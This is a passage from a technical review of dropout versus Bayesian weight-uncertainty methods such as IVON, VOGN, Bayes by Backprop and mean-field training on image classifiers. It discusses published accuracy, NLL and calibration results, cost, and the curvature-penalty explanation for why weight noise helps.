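Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found even smaller gains with longer training. They trained WRN-28-10 without dropout for 300 passes through the data, and with a dropout rate of 0.3 for 400 passes. The error on CIFAR-10 was 3.70% without dropout and 3.64% with it, and the error on CIFAR-100 was 19.31% without and 19.22% with, even though the dropout network averaged its predictions over 100 random masks. The CIFAR-10 difference is six images out of 10,000, well within the variation between runs. They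 concluded that leaving dropout out of this network saved training time without significantly affecting its performance.

Dropout helps little on these networks, probably because they already train with data augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation, which leave less overfitting to prevent. It can also make results worse, as it did in the experiment by Opperman and colleagues. A weight-uncertainty method that ties with dropout on WRN-28-10 therefore performs about as well as training with neither method.

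### Batch normalisation and noise

Batch normalisation can work against dropout. At prediction time it relies on running averages of each channel's mean and variance from training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, showed that dropout makes the stored variances wrong for prediction. Suppose a unit's output $x$ has mean zero and variance $v$. Dropout multiplies it by a mask number $z$ and divides by the probability $p$ of keeping the unit, so its variance during training is

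$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\frac{zx}{p}\right] = \frac{v}{p}.$$

Batch normalisation stores a variance of $v/p$. At prediction time dropout is off and the variance is $v$, so the normalised signal has a variance of $p$ instead of 1. Its standard deviation is 0.71 for $p = 0.5$, 0.84 for $p = 0.7$ and 0.97 for $p = 0.95$. Later layers therefore receive weaker signals than they did in training, and the error can build up through a deep network.

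One remedy is to put dropout after the last batch normalisation layer. Monte Carlo dropout should also avoid most of the problem, because it keeps the masks on at test time and the variance remains $v/p$. Standard dropout may therefore perform worse than Monte Carlo dropout on a residual network for reasons unrelated to Bayesian averaging.

Weight noise also has problems with batch normalisation. Osawa and colleagues mention that Noisy Adam, an earlier mean-field method, was unstable with it, although their own method, VOGN, worked well with it. IVON doesn't combine well with batch normalisation, so Shen and colleagues used filter response normalisation in their ImageNet network. This rescales each channel of each image without using statistics from the rest of the minibatch. Dropout is easy to add to an existing network built around batch normalisation, but getting good results from IVON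 might require replacing the normalisation layers and retraining.

### A direct comparison on ResNet-20

Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with several Bayesian methods and ordinary training. Every network trained for 200 passes with minibatches of 50 images and the same weight decay. The figures are averages over five runs from different random seeds, with standard deviations for accuracy:

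| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no dropout | 91.86% ± 0.14 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% ± 0.16 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% ± 0.17 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| VOGN | 92.37% ± 0.23 | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71% ± 0.07 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Five SGD networks, averaged | 93.57% ± 0.16 | 0.198 | 0.014 |

Here, Bayes by Backprop misclassified 76 more test images than Monte Carlo dropout, had a much higher NLL, and was no better than plain SGD on any of the three measures. IVON misclassified 86 fewer images than dropout. Both differences are several times larger than the variation between runs, so the choice of weight-uncertainty algorithm mattered more than the choice between weight uncertainty and dropout.

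Dropout didn't improve accuracy, but it lowered the NLL from 0.288 to 0.242, about two-thirds of the improvement that IVON achieved. It also tied with IVON on calibration. Shen and colleagues don't report applying temperature scaling to the SGD network, which might have reduced its disadvantage in NLL and ECE.

The researchers who ran the comparison had also developed IVON. They tuned IVON's settings on this network and data set but fixed the dropout rate at 0.05, with no record of a search for a better one. A low rate makes sense here, since ResNet-20 has only 272,000 weights and Kingma and colleagues found that small networks learn low dropout rates. Still, a proper search might have narrowed IVON's lead. Dropout averaged 32 passes to IVON's 64, but this probably didn't put dropout at a disadvantage, since using 64 passes didn't improve its results further.

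Shen and colleagues also tested whether the networks' predictions were less certain for images unlike any in their training data. They measured the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-10 image. On photographs of house numbers, this was 86.7% for SGD, 87.0% for Bayes by Backprop, 88.0% for Monte Carlo dropout and 89.2% for IVON. On photographs of flowers, Bayes by Backprop scored slightly higher than dropout, at 88.2% against 87.8%, and IVON scored 89.0%. These gaps are small, and the standard deviations on the house numbers reach 1.0 point, so the order of dropout and Bayes by Backprop could easily change.

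### IVON on larger networks

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with ordinary training on much larger networks too, but they left out dropout. AdamW in the table is a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes:

| Network and data | AdamW | SGD | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.16% | 76.63% | 77.46% |
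| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 47.33% | 61.39% | 62.68% |
| 110 layers, TinyImageNet | 50.65% | 59.39% | 61.25% |
| ResNet-20, TinyImageNet | 46.62% | 51.08% | 50.85% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 64.12% | 74.46% | 75.14% |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 65.88% | 74.19% | 75.81% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.40% | 94.03% | 94.32% |

IVON's large leads over AdamW are weak evidence of its quality as a regulariser. AdamW overfitted badly on the smaller data sets, and except on ImageNet, nearly all the settings came from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without further tuning. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that a different damping setting might have brought AdamW closer to SGD on ImageNet. IVON beat SGD, the stronger baseline, by 0.3 to 1.9 points in six of the seven cases. On ImageNet it also lowered the NLL from SGD's 0.917 to 0.869.

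The exception is ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, where IVON was slightly worse than SGD in both accuracy and NLL. A network this small probably can't fit 200 classes well even without noise, so there is little overfitting to prevent.

These results are strong evidence that weight uncertainty can work at ImageNet scale, but they don't show that it beats dropout there. Dropout's gain of 0.4 points for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 suggests that dropout wouldn't have closed the whole gap to IVON, but that gain comes from a different network.

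### Results from other groups

Osawa and colleagues tested VOGN against Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their results are not fully independent of the IVON results, because Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Rio Yokota co-wrote both papers. Ashukha and colleagues compared existing ways of averaging predictions and had no method of their own to promote. Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a new method that ties the noise in each layer to how unusual its input is. They used both dropout and mean-field training as baselines, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

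In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released a library with 19 methods and nine tasks, including Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference on both CIFAR sets and ImageNet. They did not rank the two, and they left the legend off a chart of eight ImageNet methods to discourage such comparisons. They note that simpler baselines often work best when researchers re-examine earlier results, because the original experiments had flawed protocols or too little tuning. According to Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, the library's developers tuned each method extensively over many iterations. Few published comparisons of dropout and weight uncertainty describe tuning that thorough.

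The table gives accuracy in per cent for ordinary training, dropout and weight uncertainty, followed by the NLL of the last two. Every dropout figure comes from Monte Carlo dropout:

| Comparison | Network and data | Tuning | Ordinary | Dropout | Weight uncertainty | NLL, dropout / weight uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Dropout rate fixed at 0.05; Bayes by Backprop, full KL penalty | 91.86 | 91.85 | 91.09 | 0.242 / 0.289 |
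| Shen and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Same dropout; IVON tuned on this network | 91.86 | 91.85 | 92.71 | 0.242 / 0.219 |
| Osawa and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Several dropout rates compared; VOGN tuned in stages | 86.00 | 82.85 | 84.27 | 0.51 / 0.477 |
| Osawa and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Dropout rate heavily tuned; VOGN tuned in stages | 67.79 | 65.64 | 67.38 | 1.43 / 1.37 |
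| Park and Blei | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | Best of three dropout rates; mean-field, full KL penalty | – | 91.0 | 91.9 | 0.261 / 0.291 |
| Park and Blei | ResNet-14, CIFAR-100 | Rate chosen on CIFAR-10; mean-field, full KL penalty | – | 66.3 | 67.9 | 1.205 / 1.212 |
| Park and Blei | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | As for ResNet-14 | – | 96.0 | 89.3 | 0.135 / 0.668 |
| Park and Blei | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | As for ResNet-14 | – | 80.2 | 74.2 | 0.766 / 1.197 |
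| Ashukha and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Published dropout rate of 0.3; mean-field, pretrained, tiny KL penalty | 96.30 | 96.36 | 96.36 | Tie |
| Ashukha and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | As for CIFAR-10 | 80.69 | 80.78 | 81.26 | 0.751 / 0.685 |

(Ordinary training means SGD, except that Osawa and colleagues used Adam on CIFAR-10. Ashukha and colleagues applied temperature scaling before computing the NLL.)

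### Why mean-field training succeeds in some tests and fails in others

On ResNet-14, mean-field training was more accurate than dropout by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. Bayes by Backprop, in contrast, was less accurate than dropout on ResNet-20. The dropout rate may explain the difference. Park and Blei tried rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and chose 0.1, so a lower rate may have been better still. On ResNet-20, a rate of 0.05 did not reduce accuracy compared with SGD. Park and Blei included no network without dropout, so we can't tell whether their dropout helped or hurt accuracy.

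Even on ResNet-14, mean-field training produced worse probabilities than dropout. Its expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.080, five times that of dropout, and its negative log-likelihood was higher on both data sets.

On WRN-28-10, mean-field training was 6.7 points behind dropout on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 behind on CIFAR-100. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.310. Accuracy was 89.3% and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.107 of this, and the rest must be underconfidence. A network with such low confidence in mostly correct predictions has almost certainly underfitted, probably because its weights were too noisy. Temperature scaling could have improved its NLL considerably, but not its accuracy.

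The size of the KL penalty makes underfitting easy to understand. If each weight of WRN-28-10 added one nat, the penalty would total 36.5 million nats, or 730 for each of the 50,000 training images. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats per image, so better predictions could never offset such a penalty. Nearly all the weights must therefore stay close to the prior. ResNet-14 has about 200 times fewer weights, so the same calculation gives under four nats per image, and the penalty conflicts much less with fitting the data.

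Ashukha and colleagues avoided underfitting on the same wide network. They initialized the means from a network already trained for 300 passes, then trained with weight uncertainty for another 100. They also multiplied the KL penalty by 0.00001, except for the part that amounts to weight decay. With 100 weight samples, their network tied with dropout on CIFAR-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100 by half a percentage point in accuracy and 0.066 in NLL.

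This is the best independent evidence that a mean-field Gaussian can match dropout on a large residual network, but the method barely penalizes precise weights and starts from a fully trained ordinary network. The result therefore supports using weight uncertainty to refine a trained network and average its predictions, but not the claim that weight uncertainty prevented overfitting in the first place. Because the method combined the pretrained start with the reduced penalty, we also can't tell from this comparison which of them was essential.

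A similar problem affects their results on VGG16, which has no residual connections. Weight uncertainty reached an error of 5.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.79% for Monte Carlo dropout and 5.83% for a single pass with dropout turned off. But they trained all their ordinary VGG16 networks with dropout in the fully connected layers, and the weight-uncertainty version started from one of these, so any benefit was in addition to that of dropout.

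### Accuracy and the train–test gap

Osawa and colleagues published both training and validation accuracy, which makes it possible to check the train–test gap directly. Their AlexNet results are useful here as well, since Shridhar and colleagues based their claim about dropout on a version of that network. "Augmented" means that the training images included random crops and mirror images:

| Network and data | Method | Training | Validation | Gap |
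|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 100.0% | 67.9% | 32.1 points |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 97.6% | 72.2% | 25.4 points |
| | VOGN | 79.1% | 69.0% | 10.0 points |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, augmented | Adam | 97.9% | 73.6% | 24.3 points |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 80.7% | 77.0% | 3.6 points |
| | VOGN | 81.2% | 75.5% | 5.7 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, augmented | Adam | 97.7% | 86.0% | 11.7 points |
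| | Monte Carlo dropout | 88.2% | 82.9% | 5.4 points |
| | VOGN | 91.6% | 84.3% | 7.4 points |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, augmented | SGD | 82.6% | 67.8% | 14.8 points |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 73.0% | 65.6% | 7.3 points |
| | VOGN | 73.9% | 67.4% | 6.5 points |

Both methods shrank the gap in every case, but on ResNet-18 ordinary training still had the best validation accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. VOGN was clearly worse on CIFAR-10, by 1.7 points. Its 0.4-point deficit on ImageNet is only about one and a half times its standard deviation over three runs.

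Overfitting was worst on AlexNet without augmentation. VOGN had by far the smallest gap there, but dropout classified 3.2 points more of the new images correctly. Dropout was also more accurate on AlexNet with augmentation, by 1.6 points. This is better evidence than the AlexNet results of Shridhar and colleagues, because both regularisers clearly improved on ordinary training and the comparison included repeated runs. On NLL, VOGN did better than dropout without augmentation (0.93 against 1.077) but worse with it (0.703 against 0.667).

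Osawa and colleagues attributed dropout's small gaps between training and validation accuracy to underfitting. This explanation is convincing for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where dropout lowered both accuracies and had an ECE of 0.166, twice Adam's. They also found that the results depended heavily on the dropout rate, so dropout might have matched or exceeded VOGN's accuracy at a rate better suited to the network.

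The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 have other weaknesses. All three accuracies are between 82% and 86%, whereas Shen and colleagues reached 94% using SGD with an 18-layer network. The two versions of the network may differ considerably, but such a low baseline suggests that some other part of the set-up lowered accuracy. The dropout network also used a learning rate and momentum typical of SGD, while the network without dropout used Adam, so the 3.2-point difference between them combines the effects of dropout and the optimiser.

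### What averaging is worth

Ashukha and colleagues compared each method with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of independently trained networks. They calculated how many networks the ensemble would need to give the same NLL after temperature scaling. With 100 passes through WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, dropout and weight uncertainty were each equivalent to 1.4 networks. On CIFAR-100, dropout was equivalent to 1.5 and weight uncertainty to 2.4. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 50 samples of uncertain weights were equivalent to 1.2 networks; there was no dropout version.

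On ResNet-20, five averaged SGD networks beat both IVON and dropout in accuracy and NLL, though IVON and dropout had slightly better calibration. A possible explanation for the ensemble's advantage is that IVON and dropout explore too small a region of possible weights. The networks they sample all lie near one solution and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas independently trained networks find different solutions.

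Averaging predictions over random crops and mirror images of each test picture can reduce error more than weight uncertainty does. On ImageNet, weight uncertainty lowered the error of ResNet-50 from 23.86% to 23.67%, while averaging over fifty randomly altered copies of each image lowered the ordinary network's error to 21.06%. With the same averaging, the weight-uncertainty network had an error of 21.10% and the same NLL as the ordinary network, 0.805, so it no longer had an advantage.

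Weight uncertainty kept some of its advantage on CIFAR-100. With 100 altered copies, the NLL of WRN-28-10 was 0.738 with ordinary training, 0.723 with dropout and 0.679 with weight uncertainty. The benefit thus depends on the data set, and weight uncertainty should matter more on the smaller data set.

### Training and prediction costs

Dropout adds little time to each pass through the data. In the tests by Osawa and colleagues, one pass of ResNet-18 over CIFAR-10 took 12.0 seconds with Adam and 12.5 with dropout. Dropout lengthens training mainly by slowing convergence. Ashukha and colleagues trained their wide networks for a third longer when they used dropout.

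VOGN took 53.1 seconds for the same pass over CIFAR-10, more than four times as long as dropout. The difference was smaller on ImageNet, where VOGN took 76 seconds and dropout took 46 on 128 processors. This is partly because VOGN drew five sets of weights per processor for each update on CIFAR-10 and only one on ImageNet. Computing a separate gradient for each image accounts for much of VOGN's remaining extra time.

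Bayes by Backprop was slower still on the small LeNet-5, the only network on which Osawa and colleagues could train it. It took 800 passes at 11.4 seconds each, about two and a half hours, to reach 64.6% accuracy. Dropout reached 67.7% in 210 passes and 24 minutes. The elapsed times exaggerate the difference in computation because Dropout ran on four parallel processes and Bayes by Backprop on only one, but the nearly fourfold difference in passes does not depend on the hardware.

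IVON has largely removed this disadvantage. Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 in 0.38 hours with SGD, AdamW or IVON, and in 0.68 hours with VOGN. IVON also used no more memory than SGD. Training ResNet-50 for 200 passes over ImageNet took about 30 hours on eight processors with SGD, AdamW or IVON. IVON was slower than AdamW at training a language model with 125 million weights, taking 18.5 hours rather than 15.0.

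At prediction time, IVON needs only one pass, like standard dropout, if it uses just the means of the weights. On ResNet-20, this kept most of its accuracy. In that comparison, dropout needed 32 passes to give its best probabilities, and IVON needed 64. An ensemble of five SGD networks needed five passes, but about 1.9 hours of training instead of 0.38.

Weight uncertainty can give a higher error than ordinary training when predictions use too few random draws of the weights. In tests by Ashukha and colleagues on CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 with weight uncertainty had an error of 24.38% with one draw, 20.17% with five, 19.28% with ten and 18.74% with a hundred. The ordinary network, with neither dropout nor weight uncertainty, had an error of 19.31%. Matching it therefore took ten times the computation at prediction, and a hundred draws improved on it by about half a percentage point.

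## What does the variance of the weights contribute?

The variance of the weights can help a network in two ways. During training, noise in the weights raises the loss most where the loss curves steeply, which favours flatter solutions. At prediction time, averaging over the noise makes confident errors less likely. In tests of IVON, the accuracy gain over SGD usually came mostly from training, while on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the NLL improvement came mostly from averaging. Noise on every weight does not seem necessary, and on one large network it made the results worse.

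### How noise penalises curvature

Let $L(w)$ be the data loss, summed over the training images. Weight noise moves each weight from its mean $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx L(\mu) + \sum_i g_i\sigma_i\varepsilon_i + \frac12\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope along weight $i$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the noise removes the slope term, because each $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero. It also removes every term with $i \neq j$, because the noise on different weights is independent. Since the average of $\varepsilon_i^2$ is one, what remains is

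$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(\mu) + \frac12\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, C_i,$$

with $C_i = H_{ii}$, the curvature along weight $i$. Training with noise therefore resembles training without noise on a loss with an added penalty for curvature.

Suppose a network with two weights can settle in either of two valleys, and both weights have the same $\sigma$:

| | Steep valley | Gentle valley |
|---|---|---|
| Curvatures | 300 and 4 | 40 and 4 |
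| Loss at the bottom | 10.00 | 10.20 |
| Expected loss, $\sigma = 0.02$ | 10.06 | 10.21 |
| Expected loss, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 10.38 | 10.26 |

Without noise, the loss is 0.2 lower in the steep valley than in the gentle one. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the noise adds $\frac12 \times 0.0025 \times 304 = 0.38$ to the loss in the steep valley but only 0.055 in the gentle valley, so the gentle valley now has the lower loss. The two losses are equal at a $\sigma$ of about 0.039. *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2022) illustrates the same effect with a curve that has three minima. As $\sigma$ grows, the averaged curve becomes smoother and the two sharp minima disappear.

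### Fixed and learned noise

In weight-uncertainty training, $\sigma$ is not fixed, and a network in the steep valley can reduce its noise instead of moving. The KL penalty makes this costly. With a Gaussian prior of width $s$, the best noise satisfies $1/\sigma_i^2 = C_i + 1/s^2$. Substituting this into the full objective gives

$$F \approx L(\mu) + \sum_i\left[\frac12\ln\bigl(1+s^2C_i\bigr) + \frac{\mu_i^2}{2s^2}\right].$$

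The second term in the brackets is weight decay. The first term still penalises curvature, but the penalty grows only logarithmically. With $s = 0.1$, it is 0.71 in the steep valley and 0.19 in the gentle one, so the gentle valley still has the lower total penalty if the means are equally large in both.

The difference between fixed and learned noise is clearer in very sharp directions. If the curvature along one weight rises from 300 to 3,000, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.05 adds 3.75 to the loss instead of 0.375. A learned $\sigma$ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.018, and the sum of the added loss and the KL penalty rises only from 0.69 to 1.72. Learning the variances protects weights that must be precise, but it also weakens the pressure to find a flatter solution.

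### The expansion for dropout

Gaussian dropout gives each weight a variance of $\alpha\mu_i^2$, so the expansion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L(\mu) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \mu_i^2\, C_i.$$

The network can lower this penalty by finding a flatter region or by shrinking weights in steep directions. When $\alpha = 0.25$, two weights of 0.1 with curvatures of 300 and 4 both get noise of 0.05. If the noise were learned instead, it would be 0.05 for the first weight and 0.098 for the second, because the loss is less sensitive to changes in the second.

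Standard dropout uses one random number for all the outgoing weights of a unit, so their noise is not independent. It is easier to expand the loss in the units' outputs. For one image, with $a_j$ the output of unit $j$, $K_j$ the curvature of the loss with respect to that output and $p$ the probability of keeping a unit,

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L + \frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_j a_j^2\,K_j.$$

At $p = 0.95$, the standard deviation of the noise is 23% of the unit's output, so the expansion may be fairly accurate. At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation equals the output, so the formula is only a rough guide.

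### Why flat solutions might generalise

One argument for flat solutions is that the loss on new images has slightly different valleys from the training loss. If the bottom shifts by 0.05 along the steep weight in the example, the loss at the old position rises by 0.375 if the curvature is 300, but by only 0.05 if it is 40. Hinton and van Camp's description-length argument also supports flat solutions, because a weight in a flat valley needs less precision and so takes fewer bits to send.

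However, flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example by Dinh and colleagues, a tiny network that computes $w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Dividing $w_1$ by ten and multiplying $w_2$ by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it raises the curvature along $w_1$ a hundredfold and lowers the curvature along $w_2$ by the same factor. Both versions generalise identically, so curvature alone cannot explain generalisation.

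Fixed noise of equal size on every weight affects the two versions differently. The dropout penalty is the same for both, because $\mu_i^2$ and $C_i$ change by reciprocal factors. Learned noise can also adjust to the new scale, but a Gaussian prior of fixed width still penalises some versions more than others.

### Separating training from averaging

A weight-uncertainty network may perform differently from an ordinary one for three reasons: noise during training, the KL penalty, and averaging at prediction time. Shen and colleagues tested each IVON network twice, once using only the means of the weights and once averaging the predictions of 64 sampled networks, so the difference between the two scores comes entirely from averaging.

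The difference between SGD and the IVON means arises during training. Both methods used the same weight decay in the CIFAR experiments, so that part of the KL penalty does not explain the difference. The rest of the penalty affects the means only by changing the amount of noise. But IVON also scales its steps by the estimated curvature, so the difference could come from the optimiser instead of the noise.

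Each cell gives the accuracy, with the NLL in brackets. DenseNet-121 is a 121-layer design in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and PreResNet-110 is a residual network with 110 layers:

| Network and data | SGD | IVON, means only | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.46% (1.083) | 74.51% (1.284) | 75.14% (0.912) |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 74.19% (1.204) | 75.23% (1.149) | 75.81% (0.884) |
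| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 70.74% (1.230) | 72.67% (1.118) | 73.68% (0.940) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 67.23% (1.173) | 67.87% (1.168) | 68.28% (1.113) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.63% (0.917) | 77.30% (0.884) | 77.46% (0.869) |

On ResNet-18, training with IVON and using only the mean weights raised accuracy by 0.05 points over SGD, far less than the variation between runs. The NLL was clearly worse than SGD's. The ECE was also worse, at 0.152 against 0.113, probably because the network was more overconfident. Averaging then added 0.63 points of accuracy and cut the NLL by 0.372.

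The results differ for PreResNet-110. Training raised accuracy by 1.04 points and averaging by another 0.58, so a single network already had almost two-thirds of the gain. But training accounted for only 0.055 of the 0.320 improvement in NLL.

Shen and colleagues report the same three scores for 13 combinations of network and data set. The means alone beat SGD's accuracy in 12 of them, and training improved accuracy more than averaging did in 10. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging improved the NLL more than training did in all eight cases. The pattern is less regular on larger data sets. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, most of the small gain in both accuracy and NLL came from training.

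ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet is the exception on accuracy. With the means alone, it scored 50.71%, slightly below both SGD and the averaged network. Averaging raised its ECE from 0.020 to 0.060, probably because a network that underfits has little overconfidence to correct.

Shen and colleagues tested dropout only with averaged predictions, so their results can't separate the effect of training with dropout from the effect of averaging. Older experiments allow a rough separation for accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues gained three points on CIFAR-10 with single-pass prediction, so that gain came from training. Averaging added at most 0.24 points in the published networks that Gal and Ghahramani retested. Dropout therefore seems to improve accuracy mainly through training, except where single-pass prediction fails, as it did with dropout after every convolution.

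### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Shen and colleagues suggest that IVON's gains come partly from finding flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima directly, without random weights. As *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) explains, it minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\leq\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

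At each training step, SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient. It then computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

At the bottom of a valley, weight noise adds a penalty of $\frac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the curvatures, while SAM adds $\frac12\rho^2$ times the largest curvature. In the steep valley above, with $\sigma = \rho = 0.05$, these penalties are 0.38 and 0.375. They would differ greatly in a network with a million moderately curved directions, because the noise penalty sums the curvature over all of them.

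Möllenhoff and Khan relaxed the variational objective by replacing its expected loss with a simpler function that is never smaller, constructed from the tightest convex bound. They proved that for every $\rho$ there is a fixed $\sigma$ at which the relaxed objective has the same minimisers as SAM, assuming that SAM's uphill step has length exactly $\rho$ at the solution. So SAM resembles training the means of a Gaussian whose width is fixed and the same for every weight. The theorem applies to the relaxed objective, however, so it does not show that SAM is equivalent to Bayes by Backprop or IVON.

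They also developed Bayesian SAM (bSAM), which learns a variance for each weight and averages 32 sampled networks. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, over five runs:

| Training images | SGD | SAM | VOGN | bSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 55.82% | 58.58% | 59.83% | 62.64% |
| With augmentation | 66.48% | 67.27% | – | 68.22% |

Without augmentation, SAM improves on SGD by 2.8 points, which shows that a preference for flat regions can reduce overfitting without any averaging. Augmentation shrinks SAM's gain to 0.8 points and bSAM's from 6.8 to 1.7, as one would expect of regularisers. bSAM's lead over SAM does not isolate the effect of the learned variances, because bSAM also averages its predictions and uses different step sizes.

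SAM's results also raise doubt about the flat-minima explanation for IVON. On CIFAR-100, SAM improved a single ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.54% to 78.74% and lowered its NLL from 0.98 to 0.79. With the same architecture and dataset, IVON's mean weights improved accuracy by only 0.05 points and worsened the NLL. The two papers used different settings, as their SGD baselines show, so this comparison is only suggestive. But if IVON's noise had worked like SAM in this network, the mean weights should probably have produced a larger improvement.

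### When the variances carry the information

The curvature expansion assumes that the network's output depends mostly on the means of the weights, and that the noise disturbs them only slightly. Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Networks*, showed that a network can rely on the variances instead. They fixed the mean of every weight in a layer at zero and trained only the variances.

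Such a layer can still distinguish its inputs, because the typical size of its output depends on them. For example, if a unit's two incoming weights have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1, inputs of 1 and 2 give an output with a standard deviation of 0.206, and inputs of 2 and 1 give 0.141. Both outputs average zero, but the next layers can learn to detect their typical size.

With the weights set to their means, the network was 11.3% accurate, about what it would get on MNIST by always answering "one". Averaging over random draws of the weights gave 99.4%. Neklyudov and colleagues also found that Gaussian dropout can reach this state by itself when all weights in a layer share a learned $\alpha$. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the means predicted well early in training, but between about 40 and 60 passes through the data, the information moved into the variances. In some layers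 $\alpha$ exceeded ten million, so the means were negligible compared with the noise.

The priors encouraged this. With the log-uniform prior, for example, the KL penalty is lowest when the mean is zero. When each weight had its own mean and standard deviation, the means alone still gave 99.2% accuracy, so ordinary mean-field training need not end up in this state. Still, the possibility complicates the separation above, because testing the means alone underestimates what training achieved if some of what a network has learned is in the variances. This could explain part of the poor NLL of IVON's means on ResNet-18, though nobody has shown that it does.

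The experiment also shows that a better variational objective does not always mean better predictions. With zero means, the evidence lower bound (higher is better) was −4.0 and averaged accuracy was 99.4%. With a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight, the bound was −227.9 and averaged accuracy was 99.2%. The second family of distributions includes the first, so its worse bound must come from training that stopped at a suboptimal solution.

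### Networks with only some uncertain weights

If noise on every weight were important, removing most of it should harm the results. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, tested this on WRN-28-10 with mean-field training. They used the implementation and tuned settings of Nado and colleagues for the ordinary and fully uncertain networks, and did no further tuning for the partly uncertain ones. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the NLL in brackets, averaged over three runs:

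| Uncertain weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% (0.187) | 79.33% (0.862) |
| All | 94.69% (0.214) | 77.68% (0.944) |
| Input layer | 95.70% (0.187) | 79.49% (0.861) |
| Output layer | 95.60% (0.189) | 78.92% (0.933) |
| Output layer and last block | 95.59% (0.168) | 79.00% (0.834) |

Making every weight uncertain reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. An uncertain input layer gave almost the same results as no uncertainty, which is weak evidence of a benefit. Uncertainty in the output layer and last block improved the NLL on both data sets, with little or no loss of accuracy.

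Sharma and colleagues averaged only five samples, which may have put the fully uncertain network at a disadvantage. In Ashukha and colleagues' tests of the same design, going from five samples to a hundred gained 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, so more samples might have closed much of the gap.

However, the result also appeared with methods other than mean-field training. Sharma and colleagues tested SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits late in training, on a smaller wide residual network. Uncertainty in all the weights beat the ordinary network, especially on corrupted images, but uncertainty in only the input layer and first block did better still and used an eleventh of the memory. With the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained solution, uncertain input and output layers slightly outperformed full uncertainty with 900 times fewer uncertain weights.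 The best choice of layers differed between methods, so these experiments give no general rule for choosing them.

Sharma and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide network needs only $n$ random biases to approximate any continuous distribution over $n$ outputs. A classifier needs no random biases, since an ordinary network can output the class probabilities directly. Weight noise is therefore unnecessary for expressing uncertainty about the label. It can still help training find better probabilities, an effect the theorem does not address.

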